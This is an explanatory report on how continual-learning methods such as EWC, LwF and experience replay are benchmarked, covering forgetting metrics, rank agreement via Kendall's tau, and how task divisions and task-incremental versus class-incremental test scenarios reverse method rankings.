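# Continual-Learning Evaluation: Why Methods Look Better in Single-Feature Benchmarks and How Test Protocols Change Their Ranking

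## What continual learning is and how methods are scored

Continual learning means training a model on a sequence of data whose distribution changes, with limited access to the earlier data. The sequence is called the *stream*. A *task* (some authors write *context*) is a stretch of the stream that researchers treat as one learning problem with one data distribution, and a *context switch* is the point where the stream moves from one task to another. Much of the literature uses "lifelong learning" and "incremental learning" for the same thing, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning*.

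*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes how training a network only on new data damages its earlier abilities, so practitioners tend to retrain from scratch on all the data, which is expensive. Continual learning aims for a similar result at lower cost. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), who built the software library *LibContinual*, define the goal as finding a single set of parameters with the lowest total expected loss over all tasks seen so far. The learner cannot compute this total because most of the data needed are no longer available.

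### Why a network forgets

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, which different tasks normally share. Gradient descent computes how the error on the current batch of examples would change with each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. If the batches come only from task B, weights that mattered for task A change in whatever way lowers the error on B, regardless of the effect on A. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found that small networks lost earlier material drastically after only a little training on new material. This contradicted a 1986 speculation by Hinton and colleagues that the many small updates might mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic because it was so much worse than human forgetting.

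The same network can learn both tasks if their examples are mixed together, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, compared mixed and sequential training on twenty versions of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with each version rotated by a different fixed angle. A small network reached an average accuracy of 0.89 after five passes over the shuffled data. When the same network was trained on the tasks in sequence, with five passes over each, it reached only 0.43, lower than the 0.53 it reached with a single pass over each.

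Large language models also have this problem. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all degraded as fine-tuning continued across successive instruction datasets. Another study it cites found that part of such a loss is recoverable, because the model retains the underlying knowledge but no longer responds in the form the old task requires.

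A method can trivially prevent forgetting by freezing the weights, but then the model learns nothing new. *Stability* is the ability to keep old knowledge, *plasticity* is the ability to acquire new knowledge, and most methods improve one by giving up some of the other.

### Families of methods

Surveys group continual-learning methods into three to six families, and many methods belong to more than one. Five kinds matter for the rest of this report.

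*Regularization methods* penalize changes to weights or outputs that mattered for earlier tasks. The standard example is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Let $w_i$ be the current value of weight $i$ and $a_i$ the value it had at the end of task A. While the network learns task B, EWC minimizes

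$$L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \, (w_i - a_i)^2$$

where $L_B$ is the ordinary loss on task B, the sum runs over all the weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts against the new one. $F_i$ is the importance of weight $i$ for task A, taken from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. In practice it is the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the network assigns to the labels, and it is large where a small change in the weight would alter the outputs a lot. Kirkpatrick and colleagues picture a spring that ties each weight to its old value, stiffer for the weights that matter more.

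The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The distribution over the weights given task A's data serves as the prior for task B. Because this distribution is intractable, EWC approximates it with a Gaussian that is centred on the old values $a_i$ and treats the weights as independent. Varying the penalty between weights proved essential. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave every weight the same penalty, the network kept much of task A but could not learn task B properly. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication with the same title, confirmed that EWC forgets far less than unprotected training but learns new tasks slightly less efficiently, which is the usual trade-off.

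*Distillation* also uses a penalty, but applies it to the network's outputs. Li and Hoiem (2016) proposed *Learning without Forgetting* (LwF) for cases where the old data are unavailable. Before training on the new task, they run the new images through the old network and record its probabilities for the old classes. They then train the network on the new labels while penalizing it for departing from the recorded probabilities. The new images may not represent the old task well, which Li and Hoiem acknowledge can reduce accuracy.

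*Replay* stores some past examples and mixes them into later training, so that the gradient again contains a term for the old tasks. Plain experience replay keeps a small random sample from each finished task and trains on it alongside the current task's data. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, reports that mixing 5–15% of earlier-domain data into new training text consistently preserves general abilities, though the best ratio varies. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's gradient episodic memory (GEM) instead checks whether a proposed update would raise the loss on the stored examples of any earlier task, and if so replaces it with the nearest update that would not.

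*Growing architectures* add capacity. Progressive neural networks, for example, freeze the existing weights and add new units for each new task, with connections from the layers already trained. Training on a new task therefore cannot overwrite what the network learned on earlier ones. But the model grows with every task, and the new units may perform poorly if the task has too little data to train them. The method must also select the right units at test time.

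The last kind puts a simple classifier on top of a *frozen pre-trained model*. A nearest-class-mean classifier passes each training image through a fixed network, averages the resulting feature vectors for each class, and assigns a test image to the class with the closest average. It stores one vector per class. Because the network never changes, the averages don't depend on the order in which classes arrive, so there is no forgetting. However, the method cannot learn features the pre-trained network lacks. Li, Liu and colleagues describe the arrival of pre-trained models as a shift in the field, away from learning from scratch and towards adapting existing features.

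Hou and colleagues call all of this the classical setting, in which a model learns through gradient updates to its weights before deployment. They also count memory stores, skill libraries and learning at inference time as continual learning. Those forms need different tests. Most of the comparisons between methods discussed here come from the classical setting.

### The two references

A score means little by itself, so researchers report two reference points. *Naive fine-tuning*, the usual lower baseline, trains on each new task in turn with no protection against forgetting. *Joint training*, the usual upper reference, trains on all the data at once. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's test with five passes per task, naive fine-tuning scored 0.43, EWC scored 0.61, and both GEM and joint training scored 0.89.

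Neither naive fine-tuning nor joint training is a fixed reference. With one pass per task, naive fine-tuning scored 0.53 and EWC 0.55, so changing the length of training removed nearly all of EWC's advantage over no protection. Joint training is not a strict upper limit, because with one pass it scored 0.83 and GEM scored 0.86.

### Turning a dataset into a stream

Researchers usually build a benchmark by splitting an existing classification dataset into tasks. Few benchmarks use data that really arrived over time. Split CIFAR-100, for example, divides the 100 object classes in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, into groups with no class in common, such as ten tasks of ten classes each. The model trains on the tasks one after another and is scored on test images held out from each. Other benchmarks keep the same classes in every task but transform the images, as in the rotated digits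 above or Permuted MNIST, where each task applies a different fixed shuffle to the pixels.

Split CIFAR-100 varies considerably from paper to paper. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used twenty tasks of five classes, with 2,500 training images per task. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks and reports versions of Split CIFAR-100 with anywhere from 2 to 50 classes per task. Experimenters also commonly group and order the classes at random for each run, so two papers that report results on Split CIFAR-100 may not have trained on the same sequence. Results also depend heavily on whether the model is told at test time which task an image belongs to, which a later section covers.

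### The accuracy matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato set out the evaluation method that most later work follows. They test the model on every task each time it finishes training on one. $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$, so $T$ tasks give a $T \times T$ matrix with one row per stage of training. The invented example below has three tasks of five classes each. The model is told the task, so guessing would score 0.20.

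| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Task 2 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| Task 3 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

The diagonal holds the accuracy on each task just after the model learns it. Entries below the diagonal are accuracies on earlier tasks, and entries above it are accuracies on tasks the model has not trained on yet.

*Final average accuracy* is the mean of the last row:

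$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j} = \frac{0.62 + 0.70 + 0.84}{3} = 0.72$$

*Backward transfer* compares the last row with the diagonal, leaving out the last task:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1} (R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}) = \frac{(0.62-0.80) + (0.70-0.78)}{2} = -0.13$$

A negative value means that later training hurt earlier tasks on balance. *Forgetting*, in the definition that Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) gave in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measures the fall from the best accuracy the model ever had on a task:

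$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1} \left( \max_{j \le i < T} R_{i,j} - R_{T,j} \right) = \frac{(0.86-0.62) + (0.78-0.70)}{2} = 0.16$$

The two measures disagree because learning task 2 raised accuracy on task 1 from 0.80 to 0.86. Backward transfer is measured from 0.80, so it leaves out part of the later fall. Chaudhry and colleagues measured forgetting from peak accuracy to catch such cases.

Several other measures come from the same table. *Forward transfer* is the difference between the entries just above the diagonal and the accuracy of an untrained network. If the untrained network scores 0.20, the model gains 0.04 on task 2 and 0.06 on task 3 before training on them, an average of 0.05. *Average incremental accuracy* is the mean accuracy over the tasks seen so far, averaged across all stages. Here the stage means are 0.80, 0.82 and 0.72, which average to 0.78. To measure plasticity,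 Chaudhry and colleagues proposed *intransigence*, the gap in accuracy on a new task between a jointly trained model and the continual learner. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot learning, still lists forward transfer, forgetting relative to the earlier peak and backward transfer as the measures of retention.

Final average accuracy combines how well a model first learns each task with how much later training changes that performance. It equals the mean of the diagonal plus $(T-1)/T$ times backward transfer, which in the example is $0.807 - 0.087 = 0.72$. A second, more rigid model that learned each task only to 0.72 and then forgot nothing would have the same final average accuracy. It would score better on forgetting but worse on new-task accuracy.

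Forgetting and transfer also depend on where the experimenter drew the task boundaries, because each column of the matrix is a task. Korte and colleagues point out that if a training rule doesn't use the boundaries, moving them changes the measured forgetting but not the model's accuracy on any example. The boundaries also affect training in EWC and LwF, since EWC computes its importance weights and LwF records its old outputs when a task ends.

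### Five features, usually tested apart

Five features of the problem recur in the literature. Forgetting is the loss of performance on an earlier task after training on later ones. Revisits occur when a task or class returns after an absence, which makes quick recovery valuable. Context-switch detection is needed when the task changes without notice. Pre-training gives the model useful knowledge before the stream of tasks begins, and it can change how much the model forgets. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports such resistance in robot-control experiments. Distribution shift here means that the stream includes out-of-distribution tasks, drawn from a distribution the model did not see in pre-training.

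Split CIFAR-100 in its traditional form tests the first of these and fixes the rest. No class returns, the task boundaries are announced during training, the network starts from random weights, and every task comes from the same collection of photographs. A benchmark that includes one difficulty and leaves out or fixes the others is called a *single-feature* or *siloed* benchmark. This design lets researchers study one effect under control. It also makes methods hard to compare because, as *Sequoia* (2021) notes, researchers often study a method in a small subset of the available settings, and these subsets do not always overlap. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Mundt, Hong and colleagues, 2020) argues that the usual sequences of MNIST, CIFAR or ImageNet classes neglect questions as basic as the effect of task order.

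An early test of EWC already combined revisited tasks with hidden task switches. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2016) trained an agent on ten Atari games in random order, returned to the same games several times, and left the agent to infer which game it was playing. Telling it the game improved the score only modestly. The agent was not pre-trained. *Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation (OSAKA)* (2020) later combined revisits and hidden switches with pre-training and out-of-distribution tasks.

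## How a change of test conditions can reverse a ranking

If a researcher adds a second feature to a single-feature benchmark, for example by letting old classes return, every method's score may change. The ranking changes only if the new feature affects some methods more than others.

### Difficulty and interaction

The score of method $m$ under test condition $c$ has four parts:

$$s_{m,c} = q_m + d_c + g_{m,c} + e_{m,c}$$

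Here $q_m$ is the method's average quality across conditions, and $d_c$ is the condition's difficulty, which affects all methods equally. The *interaction* $g_{m,c}$ is how much better or worse the method does under that condition than quality and difficulty predict. The last term, $e_{m,c}$, is the noise of a particular run. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on data tables, similarly splits scores into average quality, an affinity between method and dataset, and noise.

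Leaving noise aside, the gap between methods A and B under one condition is

$$s_{A,c} - s_{B,c} = (q_A - q_B) + (g_{A,c} - g_{B,c})$$

A new test condition that lowers every method's score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. Suppose method A scores 70 and method B scores 66. If the new condition lowers both scores by 20 points, A still leads by 4. If A loses 20 points and B loses 18, the lead shrinks to 2. If A loses 20 and B loses only 15, B leads by 1. The ranking therefore reverses only if the interaction between method and condition, here the difference between the two drops, is larger than the original lead.

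Lower scores, a changed ranking and a loss for the published winner are separate findings. Scores can fall simply because the test is harder. A real change in ranking requires an interaction between method and test conditions, meaning that the new conditions affect some methods' scores more than others. The published winner loses only if this interaction changes which method ranks first.

Changing the test conditions affects methods differently because they rely on different things. Hiding the task boundaries hurts EWC but not a classifier on a frozen pre-trained model. That classifier does worse on images unlike those the model was pre-trained on.

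### Why testing one feature at a time misses combinations

Five features that are each on or off give $2^5 = 32$ conditions and 10 pairs of features. A researcher who tests a base case with every feature off, then each feature alone, covers 6 of these conditions. None of the 6 has two features on, so the tests don't measure how any two features interact.

In an invented example, method A keeps a separate output layer for each task and reloads the matching layer when the experimenter announces that a task has returned. Method B is plain replay.

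| Do tasks return? | Are switches announced? | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | +4 |
| Yes | Yes | +6 |
| No | No | +1 |
| Yes | No | −2 |

Revisits alone add 2 points to A's lead, and hidden switches alone remove 3. If these effects added up, A would lead by 3 points with both features on. Instead, it trails by 2 because it cannot tell which layer to reload. This 5-point difference is the interaction between the two features, and it shows up only in the last row.

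Testing four methods with five random seeds each takes 120 training runs for the usual 6 conditions and 640 for all 32 combinations of features. Sixteen well-chosen conditions are enough to estimate all 10 pairwise effects, but only if combinations of three or more features have no additional effect. The OSAKA test, covered in a later section, combines several features, so it is not one of the usual 6.

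### Why a published lead tends to shrink

Researchers usually design a method with a particular benchmark in mind, tune it on that benchmark and publish it if it wins. Each step favours methods that suit that benchmark particularly well, and methods that were lucky. On a different benchmark, the method keeps its average quality but loses the luck, and it keeps the advantage of a good fit only to the extent that the two benchmarks are alike.

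Luck alone can produce a sizeable lead. If ten methods are equally good and each score carries noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the ten will score about 1.5 points above the average. If researchers repeat the test, that method's expected advantage is zero, even though the second test doesn't disadvantage it.

The choice of benchmark tasks can also change a ranking. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) ranked 55 models on different subsets of SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. The top five changed considerably from subset to subset. Models that did poorly on every task almost never reached the top five, so the benchmark could still filter out weak models.

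If selection were the only effect, we would expect a winner's lead to shrink towards the method's true advantage, but we wouldn't expect the winner to finish last. A large and repeatable reversal has to be explained by an interaction between the method and the test conditions.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

*Kendall's tau* measures how far two rankings of the same methods agree. It looks at every pair of methods and counts the pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders:

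$$\tau = 1 - 2 \times \frac{\text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that $(\tau + 1)/2$ is the probability that the two rankings agree on a randomly chosen pair, so a tau of 0.80 means agreement on 90% of pairs. *Ranking Under Uncertainty* (Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany, 2012) instead defines tau as the share of agreeing pairs, which runs from 0 to 1, so a tau of 0.5 in that paper is 0 on the usual scale.

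Tau weights all pairs equally, so a swap at the bottom of the table lowers it as much as a swap between first and second place. Researchers should therefore also report whether the top-ranked method changed.

### One stream cut in three ways

Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, tested how the way a stream is divided into tasks affects results. Their stream was 40 weeks of network traffic from a Czech internet provider, recorded at 10-minute intervals. They trained a small transformer, a type of neural network, to forecast one traffic measurement at the next interval for each of 100 selected internet addresses.

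They cut the same stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, which makes about 31, 9 or 6 full tasks. Each length is a whole number of weeks plus two days, so the tasks line up with weekdays the same way in all three versions. The model and the training budget stayed the same. The table gives each method's average squared forecasting error, multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better), with its rank in brackets.

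| Method | 9-day tasks | 30-day tasks | 44-day tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | 12.57 (1) | 10.52 (1) | 27.04 (2) |
| Naive fine-tuning | 12.58 (2) | 10.58 (2) | 30.38 (3) |
| Experience replay | 13.04 (3) | 10.88 (4) | 30.88 (4) |
| EWC | 13.43 (4) | 10.77 (3) | 26.95 (1) |

Four methods form six pairs. Between the 9-day and 30-day rankings, only EWC and replay swap order, so tau is $1 - 2 \times 1/6 = 0.67$. Between the 9-day and 44-day rankings, EWC moves from last to first, which changes the order of three pairs, so tau is 0. Between the 30-day and 44-day rankings, EWC overtakes two methods, so tau is 0.33.

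The forgetting scores may explain why EWC rose in the ranking. With 9-day and 30-day tasks, naive fine-tuning forgot almost nothing (0.08 and 0.11 in the same units as the error), so EWC's penalty had little forgetting to prevent and probably just slowed the learning of new tasks. With 44-day tasks, naive fine-tuning's forgetting jumped to 5.71, while EWC's was slightly below zero, meaning its errors on old tasks ended a little lower than their earlier best.

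The gaps between methods support a change in the order better than a change of winner. LwF beat naive fine-tuning by 0.01 with 9-day tasks, which is effectively a tie, and EWC beat LwF by only 0.09 with 44-day tasks. If LwF had beaten EWC with 44-day tasks, it would have won under all three divisions, and tau between the 9-day and 44-day rankings would have been 0.33. The stronger evidence of reversal is that EWC trailed naive fine-tuning by 0.85 with 9-day tasks and beat it by 3.43 with 44-day tasks.

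Errors are harder to compare across columns because Filat and colleagues divide the forecast quantity in each task by its largest value in that task's training data. Moving a task boundary can move a traffic spike from one task to another, which changes the unit of error for both. The increase in LwF's error from 10.52 to 27.04 therefore doesn't show that 44-day tasks are 2.6 times as hard. Within a column, all four methods share the same units, so their ranks are safer to compare, although the average still gives extra weight to tasks with a small maximum.

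Filat and colleagues also propose a way to check a division into tasks before any training. They measure how different the data are between neighbouring tasks and between tasks further apart, then move each boundary by up to a day and see how much these measurements change. The average change was 0.12 for 9-day tasks, 0.08 for 30-day tasks and 0.06 for 44-day tasks, so shorter tasks were more sensitive to where the boundaries fell.

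This check describes the data, and it didn't closely track the changes in ranking. The 30-day and 44-day divisions were the most alike by this measure, but their rankings agreed less than the 9-day and 30-day rankings did. Three divisions and four methods are too few to show whether the check can predict reversals.

### Stream, cut and learner

Korte and colleagues explain in general terms why the division into tasks matters. They separate three levels of a continual-learning experiment: the stream, the *task cut* that divides it into tasks, and the learner. Similarity, for example, means something different at each level. For the stream, it compares two points in the data. For the task cut, it compares two whole tasks, so it changes when the boundaries move. For the learner, it depends on the network's internal representations, so the same two tasks can be similar for one network and different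 for another.

Korte and colleagues used a *teacher-student* experiment to test the effect of dividing the same stream into different numbers of tasks. The teacher is a small network whose weights drift gradually along a fixed path, so the function it computes keeps changing. The student is a larger network that learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs by naive fine-tuning. The researchers divided the path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks and kept the total number of training examples at 10,000. After training on the whole stream, they measured the student's error on every task, averaged over five random initializations.

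When the teacher's path was divided more finely into tasks, the student did worse on tasks unlike the final one and better on tasks similar to it, even those that came early in the stream. Reversing the order of the 50 tasks reversed the pattern of errors along the path, and shuffling them removed it. The final error rose when the teacher's weights moved further.

The experiment changes the training data along with the task boundaries, because each task samples the teacher at a single point on its path and a finer cut gives the student functions that a coarser cut skips. It also uses only one plain learner, so it shows that the cut affects forgetting but doesn't test whether the cut changes the ranking of methods.

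Moving the task boundaries can change a ranking because methods use them differently, so a change that helps one method can hurt another. In replay, the boundaries determine which examples enter and leave the memory, and so which data the network trains on. Even naive fine-tuning can depend on them. In the network-traffic experiment, training on each task stopped when the error on held-out data stopped improving, so the boundaries affected how long the model trained on each part of the stream.

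Korte and colleagues also reviewed 14 benchmarks to see which properties of the data their designs specify. All of them fix whether the learner is told which task it is doing, though some don't state this clearly. Far fewer specify how broad or similar the tasks are. Only LIBERO, a set of robot-manipulation tasks, specifies which factors vary within each group of tasks and which stay fixed. Only Continual World, another robotics benchmark, quantifies how tasks relate, using the forward transfer of one reference agent.

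No benchmark in the review varied either how abruptly the data change or how each task's examples are spread over time while holding the other fixed, so researchers can't tell which of the two caused a result.

Korte and colleagues conclude that a claim that one method beats another applies to a particular setting. A learner's state at the tenth task depends on the nine before it, so two studies that present the same tasks in different orders are in effect testing different learners. To apply the result to another setting, a reader would need to know every way in which the two settings differ.

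### Noise lowers tau even when nothing has changed

Two runs of the same test rarely give exactly the same ranking. Suppose method A's true mean score is higher than method B's by one standard deviation of a single run's score. If each method is run once, A scores higher with probability 0.76. Two independent repetitions then agree on the order with probability $0.76^2 + 0.24^2 = 0.64$, so the pair contributes 0.27 to tau on average, instead of the 1 it would contribute if they always agreed. Averaging each method over five runs raises the contribution to 0.79.

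*STRABLE* derives the general formula for $k$ methods:

$$E[\tau] = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} (2p_{ij} - 1)^2, \qquad p_{ij} = \Phi\left(\frac{|\Delta_{ij}|\sqrt{N}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the test ranks methods $i$ and $j$ correctly, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. $\Delta_{ij}$ is the true gap between the two methods, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single score, and $N$ is the number of scores in each average. In STRABLE, these scores come from different datasets, but the formula also applies to repeated training runs if the noise is independent, normally distributed and equally large for every method.

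Close pairs lower tau most, because a tied pair contributes zero on average. If LwF and naive fine-tuning are truly tied with 9-day tasks and the other five pairs never change order, the expected tau between two repetitions of that test is $5/6 = 0.83$. Because the formula is an average of squares, noise alone cannot make the expected tau negative, so a tau that stays below zero over many repetitions shows a real reversal.

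A single tau from a few methods is weak evidence that two rankings agree or that they differ. If one of the 24 possible rankings of four methods is picked at random, it has a 1 in 6 chance of a tau of 0.67 or higher with a given ranking, and a 1 in 4 chance of a tau of exactly 0. Filat and colleagues report how much each method's score varied across the three divisions, but they report no repeated runs with different seeds. The single swap between their 9-day and 30-day rankings involved gaps of 0.39 and 0.11, and could easily be noise.

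Random initialization is only one source of variation. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) repeated training 200 times for each source of variation on five standard machine-learning problems. Resampling the data caused the most variation, and initialization generally caused less than half as much. The total variation was about as large as the typical improvement over earlier results claimed in published papers. In simulations, comparing one run of each method missed about 75% of real improvements.

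In continual learning, results also depend on the order of the classes. In *The Lie of the Average*, Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took six classes from CIFAR-100, divided them into three tasks and trained methods on all 90 possible sequences. One method's results differed by almost 20 percentage points between the easiest and hardest sequences.

Testing three random sequences, the usual practice, reversed the worst-case ranking found over all 90 sequences, although the protocol was the same. In the three-sequence test, EWC's worst score was 26.17% and that of DER, a method that grows the network for each task, was 24.17%. Over all 90 sequences, EWC's worst score was 12.50% and DER's was 16.83%.

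The size of the noise also varies between methods, contrary to the assumption behind the formula. In the same experiment, EWC's accuracy ranged from 12.50% to 39.00%, while RanPAC, which classifies with the features of a pre-trained model, stayed between 98.50% and 98.83%. Lai and colleagues suggest testing one easy, one hard and one random sequence, choosing the easy and hard ones by how similar the class names are. This estimates the range of accuracy better than three random sequences do, though it overestimated DER's worst score by almost 10 points.

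### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs repeated runs that vary as many sources of noise as possible, including the class order. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend comparing methods on matched runs, which in continual learning means training both methods on the same sequence of tasks. They suggest calling A better than B only if the difference is unlikely to be due to chance and A wins in at least about 75% of runs. Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, used 11 task orders per dataset to study how the number of trainable layers affects rankings.

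The repeated runs also show which effects are stable enough to interpret. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026), a study of how training data affect a model, repeated its comparisons with five seeds and calculated how much of the variation lay between comparisons and how much between seeds. On a scale where 1 means that seeds make no difference, the effect of the data's content scored 0.80, the effect of their order scored 0.52, and the effect of their arrangement scored 0.20. The direction of the arrangement effect was close to random.

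A tau between two protocols also needs a baseline tau within each protocol. A researcher can train each method with ten seeds under protocol P, split the seeds into two groups of five, rank the methods on each group and calculate tau. Repeating this for many random splits shows how much agreement to expect when the protocol hasn't changed. The same procedure gives a baseline for protocol Q. The change of protocol has affected the ranking only if tau between P and Q is clearly below both baselines. The comparison between P and Q must also use averages of five runs, because averages of fewer runs are noisier, which lowers tau even when the protocol is the same. *BenchBrowser* (2026) uses this kind of control, comparing rankings from two equally large samples of the same benchmark.

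*STRABLE*, which compares 445 machine-learning pipelines on 108 data tables, shows how such a baseline separates noise from interaction. Rankings from two separate halves of the tables agreed with an average tau of 0.86. The tau was only 0.09 between rankings from the third of tables with the most words per cell and the third with the fewest. The smaller groups could account for a small part of this drop, but almost all of it has to come from an interaction between the pipelines and text length.

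## When the learner is not told that the task has changed

An experimenter can tell a continual learner which task a test example belongs to and when the task changes during training. Either can be provided without the other, and many benchmarks signal every task change during training but don't identify the task at test time. Methods differ greatly in how much they rely on this information, so removing it can change their ranking as well as their scores.

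### Where methods use the help

Separate output heads can be used only when the task is known. The tasks share the network's hidden layers, but each has its own output units, and only the units of the identified task can receive any probability. Context-dependent gating (XdG) also requires the task's identity, because it switches off a different random set of hidden units for each task.

EWC needs to know when a task ends, because it then computes its importance weights in an extra pass over the data. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) note that the original method adds a separate penalty for every finished task, so the computation it requires grows with the number of tasks. A later version, online EWC, keeps one penalty tied to the latest saved weights and a running sum of the importances. Synaptic intelligence (SI) estimates importance continuously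 during training, but it still updates the penalty only when a task ends.

LwF saves a copy of the model at each task boundary to supply the old outputs. In van de Ven and Tolias's implementation, it also uses the task count to weight its losses. During the $N$th task, the loss on new data has weight $1/N$ and the distillation loss has weight $1 - 1/N$.

Replay depends the least on a signal that the task has changed. It needs no signal if its memory holds a random sample of the whole stream, but some implementations divide the memory equally among tasks and so need to know how many tasks there have been.

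### Three scenarios

van de Ven and Tolias sorted benchmarks by what the learner has to work out at test time. Their example is Split MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each. van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, later wrote each scenario as a function to learn, where $X$ is the set of inputs, $C$ the set of tasks and $Y$ the set of labels within a task.

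| Scenario | Question in Split MNIST | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | This digit is a 2 or a 3. Which is it? | $X \times C \to Y$ |
| Domain-incremental | Is this digit the first or the second of its pair? | $X \to Y$ |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is this? | $X \to C \times Y$ |

In task-incremental learning, the tester tells the learner which task it is being tested on. In domain-incremental learning, the tester doesn't, but the learner can manage without knowing because all tasks share the same labels. In class-incremental learning, the learner must distinguish all the classes seen so far, which means working out the task too. Li and colleagues focus on class-incremental learning in their library because learners in real applications often can't count on being told the task.

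The three scenarios describe the test and don't specify what information the learner gets during training. In the comparisons that follow, van de Ven and colleagues always supplied task labels during training, so EWC and LwF had every task boundary they needed. The differences between scenarios therefore come only from the test.

### The same methods in all three scenarios

van de Ven and colleagues ran Split CIFAR-100 with ten tasks of ten classes. All methods used the same basic network, with convolutional layers that the researchers had trained on the similar dataset CIFAR-10 and then frozen. Experience replay and A-GEM, a cheaper variant of GEM, stored 100 of the 500 training images per class. Two other replay methods store no images and learn a generative model instead: deep generative replay produces imitation images, and brain-inspired replay produces imitations of the network's internal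 features. The table gives final average accuracy in percent over ten runs, with ranks in brackets.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired replay | 79.14 (1) | 30.26 (2) | 25.81 (2) |
| LwF | 78.59 (2) | 29.45 (3) | 25.57 (3) |
| Experience replay | 76.43 (3) | 39.00 (1) | 37.57 (1) |
| EWC | 76.34 (4) | 21.65 (5) | 8.24 (6) |
| SI | 74.84 (5) | 22.58 (4) | 8.10 (7) |
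| A-GEM | 73.30 (6) | 20.51 (7) | 20.38 (4) |
| Deep generative replay | 71.40 (7) | 20.52 (6) | 9.67 (5) |
| *Naive fine-tuning* | 61.43 | 18.42 | 7.71 |
| *Joint training* | 78.78 | 46.85 | 49.78 |

All scores, including joint training's, fell when the learner was not given the task name, so much of the drop comes from the problem being harder. A random guess is right 10% of the time in the first two scenarios and 1% in the third.

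The ranking of the methods also changed. LwF beat experience replay by 2.2 points in the task-incremental test, where the tester names the task, but lost to it by 9.6 points in the domain-incremental test and 12.0 in the class-incremental test. The standard errors are 0.4 points or less, too small to explain the reversal. EWC beat A-GEM by 3.0 points with the task named and trailed it by 12.1 in the class-incremental test. Kendall's tau between the task-incremental and class-incremental rankings of the seven methods is 0.43.

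Brain-inspired replay and LwF nearly tied for first in the task-incremental ranking, but both finished well behind experience replay in the other two rankings. Experience replay did better partly because its memory held a fifth of the training images.

On Split MNIST, EWC and experience replay both scored about 99% in the task-incremental test. In the class-incremental test, EWC scored 20.6%, replay 88.8%, and naive fine-tuning 19.9%. A model that correctly classifies only the examples from the last of the five tasks would score about 20%.

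van de Ven and colleagues suggest a reason. A regularization method can learn to separate 0 from 1, then learn to separate 2 from 3 while preserving the first skill, and never get any training on telling 1 from 2. Replay puts the old and new digits in the same batch, so the network has to compare them.

Which methods work well also depends on the data. On Permuted MNIST, van de Ven and Tolias found that EWC beat deep generative replay when the model was told the task (94.7% against 92.5%), but scored far lower in the class-incremental test (25.0% against 92.2%). LwF scored 69.8% when told the task, below the 81.8% of naive fine-tuning. LwF uses new images in place of old ones, and the pixel shuffles remove any resemblance between them.

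### How separate heads flatter a method

If the task is known at test time, training a separate small network for each task avoids forgetting altogether. Van de Ven and colleagues tested this with the same total number of weights as the other methods, and it scored 76.83% on Split CIFAR-100, higher than EWC, SI and experience replay. Separate networks are therefore a fair baseline for task-incremental learning, and a method can only beat them by transferring knowledge between tasks. Most papers compare with naive fine-tuning, which is a much weaker baseline.

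In *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, Farquhar and Gal (2018) had already argued that separate heads hide failures. They tested EWC and variational continual learning (VCL), which uses its estimate of the weights after one task as the starting belief for the next. They also tested variational generative replay (VGR), which trains image generators on each task and mixes their output into later training. With separate heads on Split MNIST, all the methods looked similarly good. With one shared head, EWC and VCL classified only the most recent task correctly, while VGR was close to perfect.

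They then trained with one shared head and, only at test time, blocked the outputs of every class outside the correct task. All the methods succeeded again. The regularized networks could still tell a 0 from a 1, and using the task name at test time was enough to hide that they might otherwise label a 1 as a 7, a digit seen more recently.

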